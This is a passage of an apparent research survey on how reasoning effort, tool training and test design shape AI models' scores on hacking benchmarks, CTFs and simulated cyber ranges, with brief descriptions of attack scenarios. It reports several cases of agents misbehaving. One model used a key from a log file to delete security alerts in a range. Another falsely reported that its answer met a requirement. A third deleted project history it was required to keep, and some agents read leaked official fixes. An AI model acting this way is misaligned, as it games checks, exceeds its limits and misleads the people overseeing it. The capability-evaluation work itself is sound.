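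With thinking on, Qwen-3-8b's score on SecEval, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, fell from 68.3% to 63.2%, so the extra successes did not come from more security knowledge. Shanghai AI Lab suggests that thinking helps a model apply its knowledge over several steps. That is plausible, but the evidence here comes from just two challenges.

### A larger hacking test

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that extended reasoning helps with hacking. It tests agents on 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software. The agent gets a short description of a flaw and the program's code from before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. An automated check then runs the input on the versions from before and after the fix, and the attempt counts only if the earlier version alone crashes.

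Wang and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning on a random subset of 300 flaws, using the same scaffold throughout and a limit of 100 steps per task. GPT-5 succeeded on 23 tasks (7.7%) with minimal reasoning and 66 (22.0%) with high reasoning. The difference is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Contamination doesn't seem to explain GPT-5's successes either, since with minimal reasoning it did about as well on flaws made public after its training data ended as on older ones.

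Three other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B, gained only modestly from thinking. GPT-5 may have gained more partly because it was unusually weak without thinking. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off succeeded on 17.9% of the full set, more than twice GPT-5's rate with minimal reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to think before acting, so a setting that almost prevents this may make it perform worse than a chat model of similar quality. If so, GPT-5's jump from 7.7% to 22.0% overstates what reasoning adds to a chat model.

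Step limits may also favor agents that think. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models at different effort settings. On tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, the agent made an average of 21.5 calls to the model with reasoning off and 5.4 with low reasoning. Because the agent reread its growing history at each call, the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. An agent that takes more steps instead of thinking first will reach a limit of 15 commands, or even 100, sooner. Shanghai AI Lab and Wang and colleagues both fixed the number of steps and let the thinking agents write more. If they had fixed the number of tokens instead, the gap between agents with and without thinking might have been smaller.

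### Mixed results on other agent tasks

Thinking raised AIME scores by at least 30 points in every pair in Shanghai AI Lab's table. Results on GAIA were mixed. R1 answered 83 of the 165 questions correctly and V3 only 33, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But Qwen-3-32b fell from 56 correct answers to 43 with thinking on, and QwQ-32b got 14 right where Qwen-2.5-32b had got 22. Each drop is about one and a half standard errors, too small to show that thinking did harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain of six questions could also be due to chance.

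Even the DeepSeek result is hard to attribute to reasoning. V3 scored well below the much smaller Qwen-3-32b with thinking off, which suggests that V3 had trouble with the tools. Shanghai AI Lab used the May 2025 version of R1, in which DeepSeek had improved tool calling, and that improvement could account for much of the gap between V3 and R1.

A wider survey, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), also found no consistent benefit from more reasoning. It tested agents on nine sets of tasks in web browsing, programming, science and customer service, but not security. It compared three Claude models with and without thinking, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. More reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

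This result is weaker than it sounds because the 21 comparisons include ties, and accuracy rose in the other 15. The "high" setting also gave the Claude models only 4,096 tokens of thinking, an eighth of the length DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero at the start of training. Still, a tester can't assume that more thinking will raise an agent's score.

More thinking helps a lot on some agent tasks. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests how agents search for the right action, in episodes of five tasks each. As reasoning effort rose, the share of episodes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed rose from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version of the test. Each setting had only 20 episodes, but a rise from 2 completed episodes to 18 is very unlikely to be chance. The number of tokens the model used barely changed, because better thinking helped it avoid failed searches.

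### Why longer thinking can hurt an agent

A mathematics problem contains all the information the model needs, but an agent usually has to act to get some of it. If the agent thinks for a long time before looking, it may base a detailed plan on a wrong guess about what a file contains or how a program will respond.

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this problem in about 4,000 agent runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting or using feedback from its environment. It took three forms:

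- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps producing longer plans and hardly acts on them.
- In rogue actions, it issues a chain of commands at once, each of which assumes that the one before it worked.
- In premature disengagement, it stops because it has predicted the outcome of its work without checking.

The last of these might happen in a hacking test if, for example, an agent decided that a login page was secure without sending it a request. Similarly, on CyberGym, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation and ended its run early. It succeeded on about 2.5% of the tasks, compared with about 9% for GPT-4.1, a chat model from the same company.

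Cuadron and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each run, without knowing whether it had succeeded, and score it for overthinking from 0 to 10. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 runs. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs, but this doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, since an agent may also plan more because it is stuck on a hard bug.

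At high effort, o1 overthought slightly less than at low effort (2.4 against 2.8) and fixed more bugs (29.1% against 21.0%), so overthinking in this sense is different from thinking a lot. The way o1 called its tools mattered more than the effort setting. When Cuadron and colleagues let o1 at high effort use OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls, its success rate rose to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. They doubt that the format alone explains such a large gain, since it helped o1 much less on another test. Even so, the result fits METR's finding that early versions of o1 reasoned well but struggled with tools.

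Newer models have less trouble with tools, but more reasoning effort still does not always help them. Sun and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When they raised the effort from "high" to "xhigh", the model failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five new ones, so its total fell from 76 to 73. They ran each task once per setting, and a separate check with four runs suggests that chance could explain this kind of loss. The extra effort may not have made the model worse, but the results show no improvement.

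More effort also changes how agents work. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that agents at higher effort can spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already know, and more on finding information, checking results and recovering from errors. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their results were more likely to succeed, but checking only helps if the agent checks the right thing. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol passed at low effort, but at its highest effort it reported that its answer met a numerical requirement when the grader found that it didn't. On another, a different model at maximum effort did more checking but also deleted part of a project's history that the task required it to keep.

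Some of the benefit of higher effort came from looking up the answer. In SWE-Bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, a project's stored history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The same could happen in a hacking test if the agent can find a published solution. The agents in Shanghai AI Lab's Cybench runs had unrestricted internet access.

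Sun and colleagues got better results by starting at the lowest reasoning effort and switching to the highest only after a failure. With this method, GPT-5.6-sol solved 88.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and cost 17% less. Part of the gain comes from having two attempts, and the method needs a reliable way to tell whether the first one failed, such as the flag in a CTF.

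### Compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI has tried to put the benefit of reasoning on a common scale. Larger pre-training runs reliably produce better scores, so it estimated how much more computation a chat model would have needed in pre-training to match a reasoning model. It calls the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of several models from one family on one test, along with the computation used to train each.
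2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the computation.
3. Take a reasoning model's score and read off the curve how much computation would have produced it.
4. Divide that by the computation used to train the matching chat model.

For example, suppose the curve is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the number of tenfold increases in computation over the chat model. The chat model is at x = 0 and scores 50%. Ten times the computation is x = 1, which gives 73%, so a reasoning model that scores 73% has a gain of 10. One that scores 62% is at x = 0.5 and has a gain of 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

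Epoch AI estimated that o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its estimates of the gain for the Claude models on mathematics and science questions ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. By comparison, reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the computation used in training.

Epoch AI used the same calculation to find an even split between the gains from training and from longer thinking. The gain from training is the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and the gain from longer thinking is the further improvement with thinking on. The two gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold total gain means about 3.2-fold from each. The split depends on how long the model is allowed to think, because larger thinking budgets tended to give larger gains. With thinking on, 3.7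 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much as with it off.

There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 10 to hacking. All the tests behind it consist of questions with a single answer, and the model has no tools or environment to explore. Even among these tests, the gain varied widely. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on mock AIME problems as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI looked at a wider range of tests and found that reasoning models did better on most of them but showed essentially no improvement on about 10%.

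Epoch AI thinks reasoning helps most on tasks whose answers are easy to check, since those are the easiest to train on. CTF answers are easy to check, so reasoning should help there too, but a CTF takes much longer to attempt than a mathematics problem, and an attempt can fail because of a badly formed command as well as bad reasoning.

The calculation would also be unreliable for the hacking scores of 2024 and early 2025. When scores are close to zero, the curve is nearly flat, so a small change in score corresponds to a very large change in computation. On the invented curve above, going from 2.5% to 10% would count as a gain of 29, although on Cybench it means solving only three more challenges.

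### GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's Instant models

OpenAI's results allow a rough comparison between more pre-training and more reasoning. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's largest model at the time. OpenAI improved this model mainly by scaling up pre-training and did not train it to reason at length. With 12 attempts per challenge, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school CTFs, 16% of the collegiate ones and 2% of the professional ones. The near-final o1 that OpenAI tested in December 2024 had solved 46%, 13% and 13%.

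If the two sets of scores are comparable, pre-training raised scores as much as reasoning did on the easier challenges, but much less on the hardest, professional ones. This would make sense if the easier challenges mostly test knowledge and the professional ones require longer chains of reasoning. However, the scores come from separate reports, and OpenAI had previously changed its test method without giving details.

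OpenAI says that GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. Deep research, a web-research agent that OpenAI had trained to reason and use tools, did much better than GPT-4.5 on agent tasks. It fixed 68% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38% for GPT-4.5. On a set of tasks in acquiring and setting up computing resources, deep research scored 78% and GPT-4.5 scored 40%.

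Reasoning models that lacked deep research's tool training had less of an advantage. GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1 on paid freelance programming jobs. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini and deep research all scored 11%. On METR's own agent tasks, an early version of GPT-4.5 performed between GPT-4o and o1, but METR used a scaffold designed for o1.

OpenAI's later models come in Instant and Thinking versions, but an Instant version may also reason. GPT-5.5 Instant does, and OpenAI runs it at a low effort setting in ChatGPT. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) doesn't make clear whether the Instant version reasons, and it discusses hacking results only for the Thinking version. GPT-5.5 is therefore the only pair with hacking scores to compare.

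For the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the Instant model at xhigh effort, well above the setting that users get, to find out the most it could do. On OpenAI's cyber range, a set of 13 attack scenarios on simulated networks, GPT-5.5 Instant passed 10 (76.9%) and GPT-5.5 Thinking passed 12 (92.3%). A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. The Instant model also did worse than the Thinking model on professional CTFs and on CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real web applications.

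OpenAI describes the Instant model as significantly less capable at hacking and says it does poorly on long tasks. Two scenarios out of 13 are weak evidence for that on their own. Oddly, the model failed a basic scenario about finding a way to communicate out of a network but passed an expanded version of it.

Since both models reason, the gap between them doesn't measure what reasoning contributes. They may also differ in size, training or both. At xhigh effort, GPT-5.5 Instant, a model intended for quick answers, did better than the previous generation's GPT-5.4 Thinking on the CTFs, on CVE-Bench and on the range, where the older model passed 9 scenarios. OpenAI therefore treated GPT-5.5 Instant as "High" capability in cybersecurity, the first Instant model to receive that rating.

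### New abilities or greater reliability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that current methods of reasoning training raise a model's score by making it more likely to produce solutions that it already found occasionally before the training. On this account, the training does not teach the model to solve problems that it could not solve before.

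The researchers compared pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, for base models from several families and for versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The trained models do better with one attempt per problem, but the base models catch up when given many attempts, and they sometimes solve problems that the trained models never do. The researchers conclude that the trained models' lines of reasoning were all present in the base models, and that training made the successful ones more common but lost some others.

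This fits how the training works, since GRPO provides no learning signal from a problem if every attempt fails. But solving a problem once in hundreds of attempts is weak evidence of ability, because the model may have guessed. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. This is less of a concern in CTFs, where flags are usually far too long to guess.

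*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary training has this limit and proposes a method for overcoming it. Repeated attempts first identify problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new lines of reasoning reliable. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models.

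The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The second shows that the limit applies to a particular training method, not to reasoning models in general. Its new solutions came partly from the teacher, however, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds them alone. Outsiders can't run the same test on GPT-5 or Claude because leading developers don't release the base models behind their best systems or fully describe their training.

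OpenAI's CTF scores are also inconclusive, because 12 attempts are too few. The table shows the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, for a model with a fixed chance p of solving a challenge on each attempt.

| Chance on one attempt | pass@12 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 23% |
| 2% | 22% | 99% |
| 10% | 72% | above 99% |
| 30% | 99% | above 99% |
| 90% | above 99% | above 99% |

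Suppose reasoning training raises a model's chance of solving a challenge on a single attempt from 2% to 10%. Its pass@12 rises from 22% to 72%, but its pass@256 hardly changes, since the model could already solve the challenge. A large rise in pass@12 therefore doesn't by itself show a new ability, because we would expect the same rise if training only made existing abilities more reliable. Pass@12 also barely changes if training raises the chance from 30% to 90%, even though the model goes from usually failing a single attempt to usually succeeding.

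The distinction matters less for long attacks, because small chances of failure at each step add up. If training raised an agent's chance of success at each of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated company network from 90% to 98%, its chance of finishing would rise from about 3% to about 52% without the agent learning any new step.

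## 2025 to early 2026: reasoning models trained to use tools

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini, reasoning models that can search the web, run code and use other tools in the middle of a chain of thought. OpenAI (2025) reported that, with 12 attempts per challenge, o3 solved 89% of high-school CTF challenges, 68% of collegiate ones and 59% of professional ones, while o4-mini solved 80%, 55% and 41%. Four months earlier, o1 had solved only 13% of the professional challenges.

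o1 also had reasoning training, so adding it can't explain the jump from o1 to o3. OpenAI credits better tool use and an ability to make use of long runs. Better tool use is a plausible cause because many of o1's failures involved faulty tool calls. But OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates these two causes from others, and o3 may also have had more reasoning training or a better base model than o1.

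OpenAI reported scores without web browsing because a model with a browser could look up the answers. It made 16 attempts at each challenge and calculated pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts), but didn't explain that phrase. If it picked the best 12 of the 16 attempts, a single success would count as a full solve, whereas the standard formula would give it 0.75. OpenAI used the same wording in its later system cards, so the uncertainty affects comparisons with other testers' scores more than comparisons among these models.

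OpenAI also had an outside company, Pattern Labs, test the models on private challenges. The o3 model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The o4-mini model solved 14 easy challenges, 9 medium ones and no hard ones, for the same total of 23 out of 36. Pattern Labs found that o3 planned strategically at times, but sometimes mistook a tactical setback for a serious failure and changed its whole strategy. By contrast, GPT-4o had often failed to try a second strategy in 2024. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

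### How training on agent runs differs from training on mathematics

When a model trains on math problems, it writes the whole attempt and a program checks the answer almost at once. In an agent task, the model's text alternates with output from its tools. Developers usually exclude the tool output from the training update, because training should change how likely the model is to choose a command, not how well it predicts the computer's reply. Each agent attempt also needs a fresh copy of the system and may take minutes or hours.

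Long tasks also make successes rarer. In GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, a group of attempts provides no training signal if all of them fail. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It then finishes 0.9^40, or 1.5%, of its attempts, and the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.015)^16 ≈ 0.21

The model therefore learns nothing from about four in five groups of attempts. If the agent gets 95% of steps right, it succeeds in 13% of attempts, and 89% of groups contain at least one success. So a modest improvement in basic tool use can make reinforcement learning on long tasks much more productive.

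OpenAI has published little about how it trains agents, but it has described some of the training for its Codex models, which specialize in programming. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max builds on a model that OpenAI trained on agent tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine and computer use. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also the company's first model trained to work across several context windows, using a method called compaction. When the context window fills up, the model condenses its history and continues in a new one.

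OpenAI also trained the Codex models alongside a simulated user who changed files while the agent was working, and rewarded the agent for not undoing those changes. Unlike a mathematics problem, this environment changed while the model worked on it. The reward also depended partly on how the agent behaved during the attempt, while DeepSeek's accuracy reward depended only on the final answer.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open experiment, shows how much a model can learn about hacking from agent runs without reinforcement learning. The researchers used language models to turn CTF players' write-ups of their solutions into imitation agent runs, including made-up terminal output, so they didn't need any working challenges. Fine-tuning on these runs raised the scores of open models by up to 13.1 percentage points on three CTF sets: InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench.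 The best model, with 32 billion weights, performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For *CTF-Dojo*, the same group built 658 working challenges and fine-tuned models on only 486 runs in which an agent had actually found the flag. Scores on the same three test sets rose by up to 11.6 percentage points, and the best 32-billion-parameter model solved 31.9% of challenges with one attempt each.

Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the models learned by imitating successful runs. They show that a few hundred good examples can make a model a noticeably better hacking agent, so a jump like o3's need not come from reinforcement learning alone. But Zhuo and colleagues did not train the same models by reinforcement learning for comparison, so the results don't show how much it would have added. Imitation needs successful runs to copy and ignores failures. In reinforcement learning,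 the model produces its own runs and learns from both successes and failures, but it makes no progress on tasks it never completes. A developer could therefore use imitation first, so that the model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

### OpenAI's first cyber ranges

OpenAI introduced its first two cyber ranges with o3. One, Online Retailer, imitates the network of a small online shop. The agent starts on one machine and has to explore the network, find a password on a poorly protected server, use it to enter the shop's website, exploit a known flaw there and reach sensitive data in cloud storage. The task is difficult because the agent has to find the weaknesses and use them in the right order, though none of the steps is new or especially advanced. The other range, Simple Privilege Escalation, has only two machines and is closer to a CTF.

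OpenAI ran each range under three conditions:

- Unaided, the agent got the goal and a way into the first machine.
- With hints, it also got a rough plan.
- With solver code, it got part of the code needed to carry out the attack.

Neither o3 nor o4-mini solved either range unaided or with hints. With solver code, both models had a high success rate on both ranges.

This pattern suggests that the models' main weakness was exploitation, because the hints already gave them much of the plan by identifying the relevant parts of the network and the rough order in which to attack them. OpenAI also tracked the models' progress. In Online Retailer, they made little progress unaided and much more with hints, but got stuck when they had to run their own commands on the shop's web server. The solver code got them past that point. OpenAI calls this tracking only a rough measure because it could not automatically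 detect some important steps.

The solver-code condition also provides some of the best evidence that o3 was better than o1 at using tools. The solver code handled most of the planning and exploitation, so an agent mainly had to read it and run complicated commands correctly. Older models still struggled with this in Online Retailer and did not always read the code properly, although o1 and o3-mini could solve the simpler range when given the code.

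A model that scores zero may still have some chance of success. OpenAI made 30 attempts at Online Retailer under each condition and 16 at the simpler range. A model that succeeds 9.5% of the time has a 5% chance of failing all 30 attempts, and one that succeeds 17% of the time has the same chance of failing all 16. For example, in July 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 with a browser and a command line, failed all 16 attempts at the simpler range. A month later it succeeded in one of 30 attempts.

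### GPT-5 and a harder set of challenges

OpenAI replaced its CTF challenges in July 2025, so its later CTF scores are not comparable with o3's original ones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the new set included more recent challenges and left out trivial ones, and models scored "roughly 30–50% lower" on it. If that is a proportion of the old score, o3's 59% on professional challenges would become about 30% to 41%. If it means percentage points, the new score would be lower still.

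When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported no improvement over o3 on the new challenges, and o3 still had the best score on the professional challenges. OpenAI had expanded its ranges from two scenarios to five and dropped the solver-code condition because it was too easy. The Thinking version of GPT-5 solved none of the five scenarios unaided, though with hints it occasionally solved two of the easier ones.

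The smaller GPT-5 Thinking mini did better. It solved Simple Privilege Escalation in two of 30 unaided attempts, against none for the larger model, and with hints it became the first model to solve Online Retailer. The unaided difference could easily be chance, but the smaller model was also clearly better with hints. OpenAI says this is likely because the larger model usually made shorter runs. If so, run length mattered more here than any advantage the larger model had in reasoning.

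Pattern Labs saw more progress when it tested GPT-5, allowing up to 50 turns per challenge. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The company had changed the set slightly since testing o3, but GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed. Its average success rate in simulated network attacks was 49%, compared with 29% for o3.

*Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), reports that GPT-5 planned and carried out multi-step actions better than before, but not reliably. It sometimes identified the right approach but didn't try it, either because it didn't expect the approach to work or because it pursued simpler ideas that failed. This resembles the overthinking that Cuadron and colleagues found in programming agents.

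### GPT-5 in live competitions

GPT-5 looks stronger in three live CTFs that Palisade Research entered in 2025. It finished 25th in the ASIS qualifying contest, 49th of 474 teams in CorCTF, and 43rd of 518 in the snakeCTF qualifiers. It was in the top three for a third of the ASIS contest. The organizers had written new challenges for these events, so GPT-5 could not have seen the solutions in training.

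GPT-5 competed with some human help. Reworr and colleagues either pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. ChatGPT's solutions were sometimes wrong, but it corrected them once it had the error message.

One of the challenges, Empties, came with 19 signed messages and the source code of the system that signed them. The player had to recover the secret key, which each signature combined with random noise. Noise that was half ones and half zeros would have hidden the key completely, but only 42% of the bits in this noise were ones.

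GPT-5 found a way to combine the public data into 760 noisy readings of each bit of the key. If a bit is 0, about 0.42 × 760 = 319 of its readings should be ones. If it is 1, about 0.58 × 760 = 441 should be. Assuming the readings are independent, the standard deviation is

√(760 × 0.42 × 0.58) ≈ 13.6

The two totals are about nine standard deviations apart, so counting the ones is enough to recover almost every bit. Reworr and colleagues worked out this explanation afterwards because they could not see GPT-5's chain of thought.

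GPT-5 Pro solved Empties, a cryptography puzzle, in 35 minutes with two requests. Only 32 of the 368 teams solved it. The fastest took 25 minutes, and the median was nearly six hours. These times are counted from the puzzle's release, so they include any time teams spent on other things. Like many cryptography puzzles, Empties resembles a mathematics problem, which suits a reasoning model well.

GPT-5 solved 10 challenges across the three contests. That beat most teams because many solve few challenges and the ranking includes any team that solved at least one. The result is therefore consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was no better than o3 on CTFs, especially as Palisade did not enter o3 for comparison. It doesn't show that GPT-5 could attack a network alone, and Reworr and colleagues say AI systems still needed human guidance to combine individual exploits into a full attack.

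### Longer runs and CVE-Bench

Hacking tools can produce long logs that quickly fill a model's context window, a problem compaction was meant to address. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed the model up to 10 context windows per run. The model was the first to solve Online Retailer unaided, and OpenAI says the model's ability to handle long tasks was a main reason for its better hacking scores.

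Irregular's results for the same model suggest how much the set-up mattered. The company had little time to experiment with compaction and did not make full use of it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was clearly better than GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests, but not in Irregular's. Irregular's limited use of compaction is an obvious explanation, but the two companies also used different challenges. When METR tried compaction on its own agent tasks, it found no significant improvement over its usual scaffold.

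OpenAI changed its tests again with this release. It stopped reporting high-school and collegiate CTFs, added four range scenarios, and began counting a range as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will pass 56% of the time.

OpenAI also added CVE-Bench, a public test built on real flaws in open-source web applications. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard catalog of known security flaws. OpenAI runs only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems with the others. The agent gets a general description of its goal, but it isn't told what the flaw is and can't see the application's source code. It has to find and exploit the flaw remotely.

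OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure how consistently a model can exploit flaws that the company's experts consider fairly simple, while its CTF and range scores show whether a model can succeed at least once in many attempts. For CVE-Bench, it therefore reports pass@1, averaged over three runs in the later system cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains that consistency lets an attacker work at scale and may help the attacker avoid systems that detect repeated attempts.

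GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025, had the best score yet on professional CTFs, which OpenAI attributed partly to compaction. It also improved slightly on CVE-Bench, but OpenAI judged it too inconsistent for a "High" rating in cybersecurity.

### The first "High" rating

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, a model has High cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The next level up is Critical.

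In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model with the High rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the rating precautionary. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on CTFs, CVE-Bench and the ranges, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, though it had no definitive evidence of it. OpenAI considers good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because its ranges lack active defenders and the clutter of a real network.

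In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model that OpenAI treated as High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model solved 88% of professional CTFs with 12 attempts each. GPT-5.3-Codex had only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on CTFs, so the evidence for its improvement came mainly from the ranges.

By then, OpenAI had 15 range scenarios, and the changes to the set make the overall pass rates misleading. GPT-5.2-Codex's pass rate fell from 73% in December to 53% in February because OpenAI had added four scenarios and the model failed them all. OpenAI's 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking appears to count those four scenarios as failures, although OpenAI never ran the model on them.

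The table below separates the old scenarios from the new. It leaves out one old scenario, Leaked Token, which GPT-5.2-Codex had passed by an unintended route. OpenAI then closed that route, and the later models failed the corrected version.

| Model | 10 older scenarios | 4 new scenarios | OpenAI's pass rate on all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | not run | 47% |
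| GPT-5.2-Codex | 7 | 0 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10 | 1 | 73% |

GPT-5.3-Codex passed three more of these scenarios than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had three months earlier. A gain of three out of 14 is small when one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. In one new scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex realized that a server was running a modified program, found a copy of it, worked out how it functioned and exploited it. Earlier models could do this only when OpenAI gave them key technical details. In another scenario, the connection to the target was unreliable, and the agent had to keep testing which channels worked. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this reliably.

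The model also found shortcuts that OpenAI had left open by mistake. One scenario has simulated defenses that lock the agent out if it sets off too many alerts. GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many, then found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts. It failed this scenario after OpenAI fixed the mistake. A real attacker might delete alerts, but doing so did not show that the model could avoid detection in the first place, which the scenario was meant to test.

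CVE-Bench's contribution to the rating is less clear. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. The benchmark has 34 tasks, each run three times, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 Thinking then scored 86.27% (88 of 102), slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent. Yet OpenAI said GPT-5.4 Thinking met all its thresholds. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed one or had based the earlier judgment on other results.

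### Irregular's tests from o3 to GPT-5.4

Irregular tested each of these models on three kinds of challenge: simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading detection. The table gives the average success rate on each kind.

| Model | Network attacks | Vulnerabilities | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29% | 29% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 37% | 41% | 43% |
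| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% |

The largest jump, between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, coincides with a large change in method. Starting with GPT-5.2-Codex, Irregular used compaction and gave models up to 1,000 turns per challenge, compared with 50 for GPT-5. Irregular and AISI later studied how much a larger budget alone can raise scores. Irregular also tested GPT-5.2-Codex only on its medium and hard challenges, which should have lowered its average score. Later models probably faced harder challenges, so they may have made some progress on evasion even though their scores stayed flat.

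Progress on the hard challenges is easier to see. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved none of six, while GPT-5.4 Thinking solved all five that Irregular gave it. Most of this improvement came before the first High rating, since GPT-5.2 Thinking had already solved four of those five.

Irregular's results also don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was a turning point. Irregular retested the two GPT-5.2 models for comparison, and GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, scoring 100%, 80% and 53%. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 68% on network attacks, down from 79% in Irregular's test two months earlier, so a difference of a few points between models means little. The scaffold could also account for part of these differences, since Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and the other two in its own agent.

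Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests longer operations, in which the agent has to plan, choose between branches, obey constraints and recover when the situation changes. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges, GPT-5.2 Thinking solved one, and GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 5 of 11. GPT-5.4 Thinking was still unreliable, with an average success rate of 11%. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking on OpenAI's cyber ranges, so the two models rank in the opposite order on the two tests of long attacks.

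Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model found and combined vulnerabilities quickly but did worse when it had to stay coherent over a long sequence or make decisions under time pressure. Irregular considered the model's abilities less useful in real operations where an attacker must avoid detection, and described the High rating as a conservative choice about how to release the model.

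Another limitation of all these challenges is that someone designed them to be solvable. By the time it tested GPT-5.6 Sol later in 2026, Irregular had added a suite called FrontierCyber. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, models in this suite attack ordinary commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws or prepared route to success.

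## From late 2025: how much larger token budgets raise scores

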